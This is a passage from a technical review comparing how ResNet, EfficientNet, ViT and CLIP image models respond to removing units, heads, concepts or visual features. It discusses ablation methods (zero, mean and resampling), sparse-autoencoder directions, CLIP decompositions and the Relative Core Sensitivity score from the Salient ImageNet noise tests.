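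A random subset of more than about 100 features for CIFAR-10, or 200 for CIFAR-100, still classified almost every training image correctly. A linear map could also reconstruct the full layer from the subset almost perfectly, and the small remaining errors looked like independent noise. Doimo and colleagues call such subsets clones, and by these figures each layer held about five.

Clones explain how the error depends on width. If *n* independent estimates each have noise of size s, their average has noise of size s/√n. A layer of W features with clones of size w* contains about W/w* such estimates, so

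excess error ∝ (W/w*)^(−1/2) ∝ W^(−1/2)

where the excess is measured from the error of a large ensemble of networks. Keeping a random quarter of the layer should therefore double the excess error, provided that the quarter is still larger than a clone. If the intact network is 1 point worse than the ensemble, the reduced one will be about 2 points worse. Losing three quarters of the features would then cost only 1 point, and the network would look extremely robust. Below the threshold, the error rises faster than this rule predicts.

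Doimo and colleagues found clones only in wide networks that had reached zero error on their training images and had trained with weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. Without weight decay, the same architecture trained on the same images did not follow the rule. Widening only the last layer of a narrow network did not produce clones either, so the number of final features is a poor indicator of how redundant they are.

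Doimo and colleagues found no clones in ResNet-50 on ImageNet, even after widening it to 8,192 final features. The widened network still misclassified about 8% of its training images, and half of its features could not reconstruct the other half as they had in the smaller tasks. An ordinary ResNet-50 was found to need only about 205 features for CIFAR-10, but that test used a new classifier and an easier task, so the two findings are compatible. Doimo and colleagues did not test a transformer, so it is not known whether a ViT that fits its training images perfectly has clones.

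### The value that replaces a unit

A unit's activation *h* varies from image to image, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If an experimenter overwrites it with a constant *c*, the expected squared error is

E[(h − c)²] = σ² + (μ − c)²

Choosing the mean removes the second term, whereas choosing zero makes it μ². A third option, resampling, inserts the unit's value on another input. If that input is another ordinary image, the original value and its replacement both vary, and the expected squared error is 2σ². The table shows these errors for two units.

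| Replacement | Expected squared error | Unit with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 | Unit with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | σ² | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Value from another image | 2σ² | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Zero | σ² + μ² | 4.25 | 0.25 |

For the first unit, zeroing causes 17 times as much error as mean ablation, although both methods remove the same information about the image. For the second unit, the two methods are identical.

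The second case resembles what Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) found in a ViT-Base in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*. They removed random entries of the attention heads' outputs, before the network mixed the heads together, and measured accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet images. Replacing half of the entries with either zeros or means lowered accuracy from 80.3% to 48.7%. Using each neuron's most common value lowered it to 47.7%, and resampling lowered it to 39.3%. Resampling was especially damaging here because the replacement values came from images of random pixels instead of real photographs. With 90% of the entries replaced, all four methods left accuracy at 0.5% or below.

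Pochinkov and colleagues point out that most attention neurons vary around zero, so setting them to zero is nearly the same as setting them to their mean. This is not true of units that follow an activation function favouring positive numbers, such as the hidden MLP neurons of a ViT and most channels inside a ResNet block. The difference can matter a great deal. Berisha and colleagues' pruned DeiT-B kept far more accuracy with the means than without them. Zeroing attention neurons in a ViT is therefore a milder intervention than zeroing channels in a ResNet, even though both are called "zero ablation".

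Pochinkov and colleagues divide the damage from removing a unit into the loss of the information it carried and the disturbance from values that later layers do not normally receive. Only the loss of information is evidence of dependence on the unit. No replacement value completely removes the disturbance. For example, if a unit outputs 0 on half of the images and 4 on the other half, replacing its output with the mean gives 2, a value it never takes. Even if every replacement value is ordinary for its own unit, the combination may be one that no photograph would produce.

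Some transformers have a few units for which the choice between zeroing them and fixing them at their means is critical. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a handful of activations that are thousands of times larger than typical ones and barely change with the input. Zeroing them ruined the language models' output, but fixing them at their means made almost no difference. The paper also reports massive activations in vision transformers, including CLIP and DINOv2. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) traces very large patch vectors in these two models to a small set of neurons, called register neurons.

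In a network with layer normalisation, zeroing one large, constant entry can change all the others. Suppose a patch vector has 768 entries, of which one is always 100 and the rest vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The large entry carries no information about the image because it never changes, but it raises the standard deviation of the whole vector to about 3.7. Zeroing it reduces that figure to about 1, so after normalisation every other entry is about 3.7 times larger than it would be without the removal. Mean ablation would change nothing, because the entry's mean is also 100. Removing a random half of the vector would include this entry half of the time, so the average result might not describe what happens in either case.

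### Which units to pick

Liu and colleagues' ViT stayed accurate with 30 to 50% of its attention heads switched off, while Pochinkov and colleagues' ViT lost 32 points of accuracy with half of its attention neurons removed. The two groups removed comparable shares of the attention output, but Liu and colleagues removed whole heads and left the others intact, whereas Pochinkov and colleagues damaged nearly every head. They also used different trained networks, so the comparison is only weak evidence that scattered damage is worse.

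When specific units are targeted for removal, the method of choosing them can change the size of the gap between models. Wang and colleagues compared three ways of choosing one MLP neuron per layer to set to zero: picking the most active neuron, using an older method that follows gradients from layer to layer, and using their own method, which scores the chosen neurons jointly. The table shows the results for ViT-Base and MAE-B-16, which has nearly the same architecture but was trained differently.

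| How the neurons were picked | Change in accuracy, ViT-Base | Change in accuracy, MAE-B-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Most active | +0.07% | −2.80% |
| Older gradient method | −0.50% | −15.67% |
| Joint score | −2.40% | −26.50% |

MAE-B-16 lost more under all three methods, so the choice of method can't explain why it is the more fragile model. But the size of the difference depends on the method: MAE-B-16's loss was about 11 times that of ViT-Base with the joint score and 31 times with the older method. When Wang and colleagues scored neurons individually, the most influential ones were also distributed over the layers in nearly opposite ways in the two models. Removing neurons from only the last few layers might well give a different result from removing them from only the first few.

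Wang and colleagues scored neurons jointly and picked those that supported the right answer for each image. Because of this selection, doubling the neurons' activations instead of zeroing them raised accuracy by 2.0% in ViT-Base and 7.3% in MAE-B-16. The accuracy lost when they zeroed the neurons is therefore not comparable with the loss from removing a fixed set of units for a whole class.

Shah and colleagues removed a fixed set of filters from a ResNet-50. They used COAR scores from ten images of fences and 50 random images to find filters that mattered for the class "chain-link fence". Zeroing eight of the 22,720 filters (0.04%) lowered accuracy for that class from 66% to 20%, while overall accuracy stayed about the same. Finding out whether a ViT's accuracy on a single class is less fragile would require running the same search on it with the same number of images.

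### Units that mix visual features

All of these tests rest on the assumption that it makes sense to remove a single unit. For example, two toy networks could each detect water and fur, and classify an image as a duck if it contains water and as a dog if it contains fur. In the first, unit A is the amount of water and unit B is the amount of fur. In the second, A is water plus fur and B is water minus fur, and the final layer recovers the two amounts as (A + B)/2 and (A − B)/2. Both networks hold the same information and classify every intact image correctly.

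| Unit set to zero | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| A | Can't recognise ducks, still recognises dogs | Still recognises both |
| B | Still recognises ducks, can't recognise dogs | Can only guess |

In the first network, each unit matters for one class. In the second, one unit seems useless and the other seems essential for every class. The two networks contain the same information, because the second is the first with its axes rotated. Zhou and colleagues' random-rotation control relied on the same fact.

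This would bias a comparison if one family mixed visual features within units more than another. Kim, Kim and colleagues, in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, describe ViTs as more prone to such mixing than convolutional networks. To separate the features, they used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a long list of directions and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of only a few of them:

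x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b

where the dᵢ are the learned directions, b is a constant vector, and all but a few of the zᵢ are zero. In a blind test, people found these directions easier to interpret than raw neurons in every layer.

Kim and colleagues then kept the dimensions or directions that seemed most important for an image's class and replaced the others with their median values. The table shows how much of the class's score remained for three transformers with different training, averaged over selections of different sizes.

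| What was kept | Supervised ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random residual-stream dimensions | 24.9% | 24.7% | 25.0% |
| Selected residual-stream dimensions | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Random sparse-autoencoder directions | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Selected sparse-autoencoder directions | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

CLIP seems to spread its information very evenly across its dimensions, since a careful selection of them preserved hardly more than a random one. But when measured by learned directions, it depends on relatively small groups, much as the supervised ViT does, and the gap between the two models shrinks from 29 points to 12. Much of the apparent effect of CLIP's training may therefore have been a difference in how its visual features line up with its dimensions.

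This comparison has limitations. Scores cannot exceed 100%, which compresses differences near the top. Kim and colleagues also selected the units with gradient-based estimates, which may work better for directions than for dimensions. The autoencoders left up to 15% of the variance in the activations unexplained, although the researchers tracked this remainder separately. Even so, the comparison provides the kind of evidence needed to support the measurement view, because it holds the networks constant and changes only what counts as a unit.

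The same group used a sparse autoencoder to show that accuracy can hide a model's dependence on a feature. Graffiti often appears on freight cars in ImageNet, and the supervised ViT had learned to treat it as a sign of one. For each of seven classes with a known problem like this, Kim and colleagues found the direction for the misleading visual feature and removed it. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%, but the model's ability to tell real members of these classes from images with only the misleading feature rose from 0.854 to 0.904, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

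Kim and colleagues tested only transformers. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) trained sparse autoencoders in both convolutional networks and ViTs, which suggests a common unit for comparing the two. Its networks have special layers that allow each class score to be split exactly into contributions from the learned directions. In one example, a direction for the colour yellow supplied 4.3% of the score for "school bus". This is not the same as the effect of ablating that direction, because the weight given to each direction in these networks depends on the whole input, so removing yellow would also change what the other directions contribute. The standard versions of all four families lack these special layers.

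### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison would start with a ResNet, an EfficientNet and a ViT trained on the same images with similar augmentation and regularisation. It would need several copies of each, because copies of one design can differ a lot. The fair way to include CLIP is to train both a ResNet and a ViT with its method, on the same captions. The removals themselves would need at least these controls:

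1. Remove one kind of unit at a time, such as the MLP neurons of the ViT and the inner channels of the ResNet and EfficientNet blocks. Remove whole channels, because average pooling can smooth over scattered zeros like those in Naseer and colleagues' test.
2. Plot the loss against both the share and the number of units removed, and include wider and narrower versions of each design. No single pair of networks can match in width, depth, total weights and accuracy at once.
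3. Overwrite activations after any normalisation and activation function, once with zero and once with the mean. If the two curves differ greatly, much of the damage comes from abnormal values.
4. Use many random orders and one method of targeted selection for all networks. Choose the units on one set of images and measure the damage on another.
5. Keep the original classifier, and report results from a retrained one separately.
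6. Measure margins and class accuracy as well as overall accuracy, and repeat the test with sparse-autoencoder directions that explain a similar share of the variance in each network.

None of the experiments described so far meets all of these conditions for even two of the four families. An easier first step would be to repeat Shah and colleagues' comparison on the same ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, but remove only MLP neurons from the ViT and insert mean values in both networks. If the ResNet still lost much more accuracy at 15%, the measurement view would no longer have its best explanation for that gap. If the curves moved together, the original result would mostly reflect the values that replaced the missing filters and the choice of which rows to count.

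## What happens when parts of a CLIP image encoder are removed

OpenAI trained CLIP's ResNet and ViT encoders with the same method on the same captioned images, so comparing them would help separate the effects of architecture from those of training. If the ViTs tolerated the loss of units much better than the ResNets, different training images could not be the reason. No published study appears to have made this comparison. Several groups have removed heads, neurons or concepts from CLIP encoders, but each used its own removal method and tested only ResNets or only ViTs.

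### The image vector as a sum

In a CLIP-ViT (a CLIP model with a ViT image encoder), a matrix P converts the final state of the class token into the image vector v. Because of the residual stream, v is also a sum of contributions from all the layers. Leaving out normalisation, Gandelsman and colleagues write it as

v = Pz₀ + Σ Pmₗ + Σ cₗₕᵢ

Here z₀ is the class token's starting vector, and mₗ is what the MLP of layer *l* adds to the class token. The term cₗₕᵢ is what attention head *h* of layer *l* brings in from position *i* in the image:

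cₗₕᵢ = aₗₕᵢ P Wₗₕ zᵢ

where zᵢ is the vector at that position, Wₗₕ is a matrix that the head has learned, and aₗₕᵢ is the share of its attention that the class token gives to that position. Adding up all the terms for one head gives that head's contribution, and adding up all the terms for one position gives that patch's contribution.

A class score is the similarity between the image vector v and the text vector of the class, so each term in v adds some amount to each score. If a head adds 0.03 to the "duck" score of a duck photograph but 0.01 on average over all images, then mean ablation, which replaces the head's term with its average over all images, lowers the photograph's "duck" score by 0.02.

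Gandelsman and colleagues tested three CLIP-ViTs trained on two billion captioned images. They replaced the direct contributions of all the MLP layers at once with their means and measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet.

| Encoder | Intact | MLP contributions replaced |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 70.2% | 67.0% |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.3% | 74.1% |
| ViT-H/14 | 78.0% | 76.3% |

Replacing the contributions of all but the last four attention layers also had little effect on accuracy, whereas replacing those of the last four reduced it drastically. This fits the sudden decline that Balasubramanian and colleagues saw in CLIP.

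In ViT-L/14, the last four layers contain 64 of the 384 heads. Gandelsman and colleagues kept only the contributions of these 64 heads and reduced each to a combination of 60 directions, the text vectors of descriptions such as "An image with dogs". Accuracy was still 72.8%. A sixth of the heads therefore directly supply almost all the information in the image vector that classification needs. This test again measures only direct effects, so it does not show that the earlier layers are dispensable.

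### Neurons that act through later heads

The MLP neurons contribute little to the image vector directly, but later heads can pick up what they write. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024), the same researchers measured this route. A neuron adds its activation pᵢ times a fixed vector w to the residual stream at each position *i*. Its second-order effect is the total that later heads carry from there to the output:

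φ = Σ (pᵢ aₗₕᵢ)(P Wₗₕ w)

where the sum runs over later layers, their heads and all positions. The formula leaves out whatever later MLP layers compute from the neuron, as well as any change it causes in where the heads attend.

One experiment removed all the neurons of layer 9 from OpenAI's 12-layer ViT-B/32 in two ways. Replacing only the neurons' second-order effects with their means left ImageNet accuracy at 29.6%. Overwriting the activations themselves with their means and letting the later layers recompute left it at 52.3%. Overwriting the activations blocks every route out of the neurons, yet it reduced accuracy much less.

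The researchers attribute this to self-repair, in which later layers compensate for the removal, as *The Hydra Effect* reported in language models. Their result suggests that self-repair also happens in an image encoder. But part of the 23-point gap may have another cause. Subtracting only the second-order effects leaves in place everything that later layers computed while the neurons were still active, so the resulting image vector combines parts of two states of the network.

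Each neuron had a large second-order effect on fewer than 2% of images. Replacing each neuron's effect on all the other images with its mean, for every neuron in a layer at once, did not reduce accuracy much. Replacing it on just the 100 images where it was largest lowered accuracy significantly. In this respect the neurons resemble the bed unit in AlexNet.

Many neurons also responded to unrelated things, such as ships and cars. To show that this affects CLIP's answers, the researchers generated pictures that combined one animal or vehicle with objects that the relevant neurons linked to a different one. When CLIP had to tell dogs from deer, about 23% of these pictures fooled it, compared with 0.3% when the researchers chose the neurons at random. Removing such a neuron can therefore reduce accuracy on classes that share no visual features.

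### Heads whose removal helps

In *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) suppressed each of the 144 attention heads in a ViT-B encoder, one at a time. They used Chinese-CLIP, which learned from about 200 million images with Chinese captions, and had it find the image that matched a caption. They measured mean recall, the average of how often the right image ranked first, in the top five and in the top ten. The intact model scored 79.9%. Suppressing the most harmful head raised this to 81.1%, while suppressing the most useful one lowered it by up to 3.7 points.

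Lin and colleagues used a weaker intervention than zero or mean ablation. They multiplied a head's attention to the image patches by 0.1, then rescaled all of the head's attention so that it again added up to 100%. This cuts the patches' share from 50% to 9% in a head that gives half of its attention to the class token, but only from 99% to 91% in a head that gives the class token 1%. A head that seems unimportant in this test may therefore have kept working almost normally.

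Luck probably explains some of the improvement, since the best of 144 results on 1,000 captions is likely to be a fortunate one. Lin and colleagues provide a partial check by suppressing together all the heads whose individual suppression had helped. Mean recall rose by 2.6 points on the images used to choose the heads and by 1.5 points on separate test images.

Suppressing combinations of heads chosen by a search raised the zero-shot ImageNet accuracy of English-language CLIP models from 68.1% to 69.2% for ViT-B, from 72.6% to 74.1% for ViT-L and from 76.2% to 77.3% for ViT-H. In a similar search for image retrieval, the best combinations suppressed 31% of the heads in ViT-B and 40% in ViT-H. Suppressing heads chosen on ordinary photographs improved retrieval for other natural images but reduced it from 17.1% to 14.6% for pictures of computer code, calculations and Chinese text.

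Removing a head can help because CLIP learned to match images with captions rather than to name objects. Captions often mention places, numbers and written words, so a head that tracks these is useful for matching but can mislead CLIP when it has to name an object. Gandelsman and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset that shows land and water birds on both land and water backgrounds. They replaced the contributions of heads that specialise in location with their means. In ViT-L/14, this raised accuracy on the worst-affected combination of bird and background from 47.7% to 72.9%. The best of five random sets of ten heads raised it to 57.7%, so the choice of heads mattered, but even an arbitrary removal could help. In ViT-H/14, replacing the location heads' contributions raised accuracy less, from 37.2% to 43.3%.

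If accuracy stays the same after a head is removed, the head was not necessarily redundant. Suppose that, out of 1,000 answers, removing a head corrects 30 wrong ones and makes 30 right ones wrong. Accuracy doesn't change, but 60 answers do, because no other part of the encoder compensated for the missing head. Removing many heads at random takes out both helpful and harmful ones, and their effects partly cancel. An experimenter can detect this by counting changed answers as well as measuring lost accuracy.

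### Neurons and heads in CLIP-ResNet

The decomposition of CLIP-ViT doesn't work for the ResNet encoders. After each addition in a ResNet block, a function called ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the output is no longer a sum of the layers' contributions. For example, if one layer contributes 3 and another −5, ReLU turns their total of −2 into 0, which can't be split into a fixed share for each layer.

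*Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, by Bu and Gandelsman, therefore covers only the last convolutional layer and the attention-pooling layer after it. What they call a neuron is a channel of that convolutional layer. Apart from constants, the image vector is

v = Σₙ Σₕ (Σᵢ aₕᵢ zᵢₙ) Wₙₕ

where zᵢₙ is the activation of neuron *n* at position *i*, aₕᵢ is the attention that head *h* pays to that position, and Wₙₕ is a fixed vector for that neuron and head. Bu and Gandelsman replaced each contribution with its best approximation along one or more fixed directions and measured accuracy on ImageNet in two large ResNet encoders.

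| What each contribution could use | RN50x16 | RN50x64 |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction (intact) | 70.7% | 73.9% |
| One direction per neuron-head pair | 70.7% | 73.9% |
| One direction per neuron | 66.9% | 71.0% |
| Two directions per neuron | 69.0% | 72.8% |
| Three directions per neuron | 69.7% | 73.3% |

The paper presents the result for pairs as an empirical finding, but it follows from the formula. The expression in brackets is a single number, so a pair can only scale its one vector Wₙₕ. The finding that a neuron needs more than one direction is more informative. One direction would be enough if all the heads attended to the same positions, but they attend to different positions, so the same neuron can move the image vector in different directions depending on where in the image it is active. For instance, one neuron responded to butterflies in general, while its pairing with one head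 responded to clothing with butterflies on it.

In CLIP-ViT, Gandelsman and colleagues approximated the second-order effects of all the neurons in a layer with one direction per neuron, and accuracy hardly fell. The ViT test was easier than the ResNet test, so this result doesn't show that ViT neurons have simpler roles. They approximated one layer at a time and left the contributions of the others intact, whereas everything in the ResNet's image vector passes through the layer that Bu and Gandelsman approximated.

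The ResNet results also depend heavily on what counts as a part. Bu and Gandelsman ranked the pairs by the size of their contributions, and keeping the top 20% while replacing the rest with their means lowered accuracy by only about 5%. When they kept just the top 10%, accuracy was nearly 38 points higher for pairs than for whole neurons. Removing a pair removes only one of a neuron's routes to the output, so the same encoder looks much more tolerant when the parts removed are pairs rather than whole neurons. This supports the measurement view, although it concerns only the last layer.

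### Removing concepts from the score

Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, removed concepts instead of units from RN50, a CLIP encoder based on ResNet-50. Each concept is a phrase, such as "a red head", with a direction in the space that images and texts share. The researchers adjusted 4,751 of these directions until the following sum gave nearly the same results as CLIP's own scores:

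score of class *k* = Σⱼ (v · Aⱼ)(tₖ · Aⱼ)

where Aⱼ is the direction of concept *j* and tₖ is the text vector of class *k*. A concept contributes a lot if it fits both the image and the class name. For 5,000 images from a 100-class subset of ImageNet, they subtracted the largest contributions and counted how often the predicted class changed.

| Concepts removed | Predictions changed |
|---|---|
| Top 1 | 5.9% |
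| Top 3 | 9.9% |
| Top 5 | 13.2% |
| Top 10 | 16.9% |
| 10 random concepts | 1.4% |

The chosen concepts clearly matter more to the score than random ones do. But the subtraction happens after the encoder has finished, so no layer can compensate for the loss or amplify it. The figures therefore don't measure how well the encoder tolerates internal damage. They also count every changed answer, including wrong answers that became right, so accuracy probably fell by less than the figures suggest.

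Overlap between the concepts makes each removal look less important. The average similarity between two concept directions was 0.75, on a scale where identical directions score 1. Subtracting "a red head" would leave much of the same information in "a red crest on the head". The translation into concepts was also imperfect. Even with nothing removed, the sum's prediction differed from CLIP's for about 7% of images, which is a larger share than removing the top concept changed.

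It is also unclear whether the rival classes lost their top concepts too. If only the winning class did, some of the changes would occur just because that class was put at a disadvantage. Ozdemir and colleagues also trained concept directions for two CLIP-ViTs, but they report removals only for RN50. Repeating the removals on a ViT would be easy, but it would compare the two encoders' final image vectors, not how well the encoders tolerate losing units.

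### Do zero-shot scores lie closer together?

Under the score-margin hypothesis, the same amount of internal damage might change more answers in an encoder whose class scores are closer together. Zero-shot CLIP could be vulnerable in this way because its class weights come from sentences that differ by only a word or two, whereas ordinary training adjusts the weights specifically to separate the classes.

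CLIP's zero-shot margins look small. Ren, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into the Openness of CLIP*, compared each image's similarity to its correct description with its similarity to competing ones. The differences clustered near zero, with a median of 0.005. CLIP multiplies similarities by 100 before converting them into probabilities (*Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models*, 2023), so a difference of 0.005 becomes 0.5, which makes the correct class about 1.6 times as probable as its rival.

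However, Ren and colleagues did not measure a trained classifier alongside CLIP, and comparing raw margins would not settle the matter anyway. Multiplying every score by 100 makes the margins 100 times larger without changing how easily an answer flips. A better measure is how far the image vector v would have to move before class *b* overtook class *a*:

distance = v · (tₐ − t_b) / |tₐ − t_b|

The numerator is the margin if all the vectors have length 1. If the margin is 0.005 and the two text vectors are 0.5 apart, the distance is 0.01, or 1% of the image vector's length. With a margin of 0.0025 and text vectors 0.25 apart, the distance is still 0.01. Similar text vectors shrink the margin, but they also shrink the effect of any damage on it. The hypothesis is true only if the distances are smaller for a zero-shot classifier than for a trained one, relative to the shift that the damage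 causes. No published measurement seems to compare these distances for the two classifiers on the same encoder.

There is indirect evidence for this. *Stability-Aware Self-Training for CLIP under Cross-Modal Anchoring Mismatch* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted CLIP to new image collections by repeatedly training it on its own predictions. Predictions switched between training rounds more often when text vectors, rather than averages of image vectors, represented the classes. In a set of flower photographs, the top two classes for the images that switched differed by only 0.21 degrees in their angle to the image vector. The changes during training were small and may differ from the large, abrupt changes that ablation causes.

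Margins also depend on how a model learned to match images and text. *Language as a Label* (2025) compared models on photographs of everyday postures. OpenCLIP and MetaCLIP, which are trained by scoring candidate texts against one another, had larger gaps between their top two classes than SigLIP, which scores each image-text pair separately. SigLIP was also more sensitive to the wording of the class descriptions. *Understanding Transferable Representation Learning and Zero-shot Transfer in CLIP* (2023) found that adding a regularisation term to CLIP's training made small margins between matching and mismatched pairs less common, so such margins are not inherent to zero-shot classification.

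CLIP models with ResNet and ViT encoders may also differ in their margins, meaning how far the correct class outscores its rivals. Ren and colleagues added the names of other classes as wrong options and measured the average drop in accuracy. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell by 13.4 points with a ResNet-101 encoder, 9.1 with ViT-B/32 and 7.7 with ViT-B/16. On one grouping of ImageNet classes, the drops were nearly equal, at 3.1, 3.0 and 2.5 points. If narrow margins also make answers more likely to change when parts of the encoder are removed, CLIP-ResNet might look more fragile on CIFAR-100 for reasons unrelated to redundancy, and ImageNet would give a fairer comparison.

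### A matched test of CLIP-ResNet and CLIP-ViT

OpenAI's RN50 and ViT-B/32 would make a reasonable pair for comparison because their accuracies are similar. In Ozdemir and colleagues' tests on the 100-class subset, the intact RN50 scored 68.0% on 80 of the classes and 70.7% on the other 20, while ViT-B/32 scored 70.3% and 71.5%.

The test would need the same controls as any other comparison of a ResNet with a ViT, and all later layers would have to recompute their outputs. Measuring only direct contributions would not work, because those of a ResNet's early layers cannot be separated out. Replacing removed outputs with their means would be safer than setting them to zero, since both encoders contain register neurons. The ResNet's attention-pooling layer needs a separate test because it works like part of a transformer. If this pooling reduced the spread of damage to the convolutional layers,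 the result would not apply to an ordinary ResNet.

RN50 and ViT-B/32 also have separately trained text encoders, so the sentence "A photo of a duck." gives them different class weights. To remove this difference, the experimenter could run every ablation on each encoder twice, once with the text vectors and once with a trained linear classifier. Radford and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP was about as accurate on ImageNet as a linear classifier trained on the same image vectors with 16 labelled images per class. With this classifier, the two runs would have the same encoder and damage, and nearly the same initial accuracy. If more answers changed with the text vectors, that would directly support the score-margin hypothesis. If the ViT tolerated more damage than the ResNet with both kinds of class weights, the difference would more likely come from the encoders.

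## Removing the same visual feature from ResNet, EfficientNet, ViT and CLIP

No published study appears to have removed units from all four families under one protocol. In the closest comparison, Singla and colleagues left the models' units intact and added noise to the same patterns in the same pictures, then measured how much accuracy a ResNet-50, an EfficientNet-B7, a ViT-B/32 and a CLIP ViT-B/32 lost. Their results concern dependence on visual features rather than on units, but differences between the models could again come from architecture, training or measurement.

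### Covering a visual feature with noise

To run this test on thousands of pictures, the experimenter has to find a pattern such as water in each one without outlining it by hand. Singla and Feizi developed a method for this and used it to build Salient ImageNet, a set of 52,521 pictures from 232 ImageNet classes. Singla and colleagues extended the set to all 1,000 classes and called the larger version Salient ImageNet-1M.

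Both groups used a separate ResNet-50 as a detector. It had undergone adversarial training, which means that it learned from images altered slightly to mislead it. The neural features of such networks tend to respond to patterns that people can recognise. For each class, the procedure was as follows:

1. Pick the five neural features that contribute most to the detector's score for the class.
2. Show five crowd workers the pictures that activate each neural feature most strongly, with the responding region highlighted. If most of them think the pattern is part of the object, it counts as core. Otherwise it counts as spurious.
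3. Take the 65 training images of the class that activate the neural feature most strongly, about 5% of the class.
4. Enlarge the detector's grid of activations for that neural feature to the size of the picture and rescale it to values between 0 and 1. The result is a mask that shows where the visual feature is.
5. Add noise according to the mask, and compare the tested model's accuracy on the 65 pictures with and without the noise.

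The noise changes each pixel value as follows:

new value = old value + 0.25 × m × z

where m is the mask's value at that pixel and z is a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so where the mask is strongest, the noise typically shifts a value by about a quarter of the full range. This makes the pattern harder to recognise but doesn't erase it.

The workers labelled 5,000 pairs of a class and a neural feature, and judged 630 of them, spread over 357 classes, to be spurious. Other workers checked whether the masks marked the same pattern across many pictures. They did for 96% of the core pairs but only 87% of the spurious ones, so the spurious masks are less reliable.

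### What the four models lost

Singla and colleagues published a gallery of spurious features that lists the accuracy of all four models before and after the noise. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost, with averages calculated from the individual examples.

| Class and neural feature | ResNet-50 | CLIP ViT-B/32 | EfficientNet-B7 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
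| Loggerhead (a sea turtle), 981 | 74 | 54 | 35 | 31 |
| Three-toed sloth, 1199 | 65 | 68 | 25 | 5 |
| Marmot, 820 | 65 | 48 | 25 | 40 |
| Mountain tent, 1239 | 48 | 75 | 11 | 20 |
| Average of the first 16 examples | 48 | 48 | 21 | 18 |
| Average of the 40 examples that list all four models | 37 | 38 | 15 | 12 |

Of the 65 loggerhead pictures, ResNet-50 classified 63 correctly before the noise and 15 after it. ViT-B/32 went from 50 to 30. On average, ResNet-50 and CLIP lost more than twice as much accuracy as EfficientNet and ViT. ResNet-50 lost more than CLIP in eight of the first 16 examples, and CLIP lost more in the other eight.

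CLIP looks worse if we take its starting accuracy into account. Over those 16 examples, it classified only 80% of the intact pictures correctly, compared with 95% for ResNet-50, 93% for EfficientNet and 89% for ViT. With the noise, CLIP lost about 60% of its correct answers, compared with 51% for ResNet-50, 23% for EfficientNet and 20% for ViT. A low starting accuracy can also hide dependence on a feature. CLIP recognised only 7 of the 65 intact pictures of rubber erasers, so its accuracy on them could not fall by more than 11 points.

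This comparison isn't entirely fair to CLIP, because the pictures come from ImageNet's training set and only the other three models were trained on their labels.

The examples are illustrations rather than a random sample. The later ones show smaller losses than the first 16, so the striking cases seem to come first in the gallery. The features were found using a ResNet-50, so they may favour patterns that matter to other ResNet-50s. ResNet-50 is by far the smallest of the four models and was trained on less data than ViT-B/32.

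The masks are also coarse, because the detector's last grid has only 7 × 7 cells. A mask for the water around a turtle can easily cover part of the turtle too. Singla and colleagues acknowledge that the mask for a spurious feature may cover much of the object. Some of the losses in the gallery may therefore come from noise on the object.

### Noise on the object and noise around it

For their main test, Singla and colleagues avoided this overlap by merging all the core masks for each picture, expanding the merged mask to cover the object more fully, and treating everything outside it as surroundings. They then tested 42 models on about 227,000 pictures, once with noise on the object and once with noise around it.

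Some networks tolerate noise well wherever it is, so the researchers scaled the difference between the two results. They adapted their formula from Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds*, and called the score Relative Core Sensitivity (RCS):

RCS = (a_around − a_on) / (2 × min(ā, 1 − ā))

Here a_around is the accuracy with noise around the object, a_on is the accuracy with noise on it, and ā is the average of the two. The denominator is the largest gap possible for that average. A high RCS means noise on the object lowers accuracy much more than noise around it.

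ResNet-50 scored 84.47% with noise around the object and 57.59% with noise on it. These scores average 71.03%, and two scores with that average can differ by at most 57.94 points (100% and 42.06%). ResNet-50's scores differ by 26.88 points, so its RCS is 26.88/57.94, or 46.4%. ViT-B/32 scored 82.55% and 74.67% in the same two tests. Its gap of 7.88 points out of a possible 42.78 gives an RCS of 18.4%.

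Convolutional networks had an average RCS of 41% and transformers 23%. CLIP's ViTs had the lowest scores, at 14.5% and 12.2%. Singla and colleagues conclude that transformers rely more on spurious features than convolutional networks do, and that CLIP's ViTs are especially susceptible.

Noise around the object lowered ViT-B/32's accuracy by 5.1 points and ResNet-50's by 7.8. Noise on the object lowered ViT-B/32's accuracy by 13.0 points and ResNet-50's by 34.6. The ViT lost less in both cases, and its low RCS reflects its small loss from noise on the object. ResNet-50's accuracy depends more on the surroundings in absolute terms, but the ViT depends more on them relative to the object.

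The absolute losses also fit the gallery, with ResNet-50 and CLIP losing the most. With noise around the object, CLIP ViT-B/32 lost 7.7 points, almost the same as ResNet-50. The main test did not include EfficientNet-B7, but the smaller EfficientNet-B0 lost only 1.3 points.

### Ordinary mistakes lower the score

The scaling in RCS has a side effect that Singla and colleagues don't discuss. Let L_on and L_around be the points of accuracy that a model loses to each kind of noise, and E its error rate on the clean pictures. If ā is at least 50%, the formula can be rewritten as

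RCS = (L_on − L_around) / (L_on + L_around + 2E)

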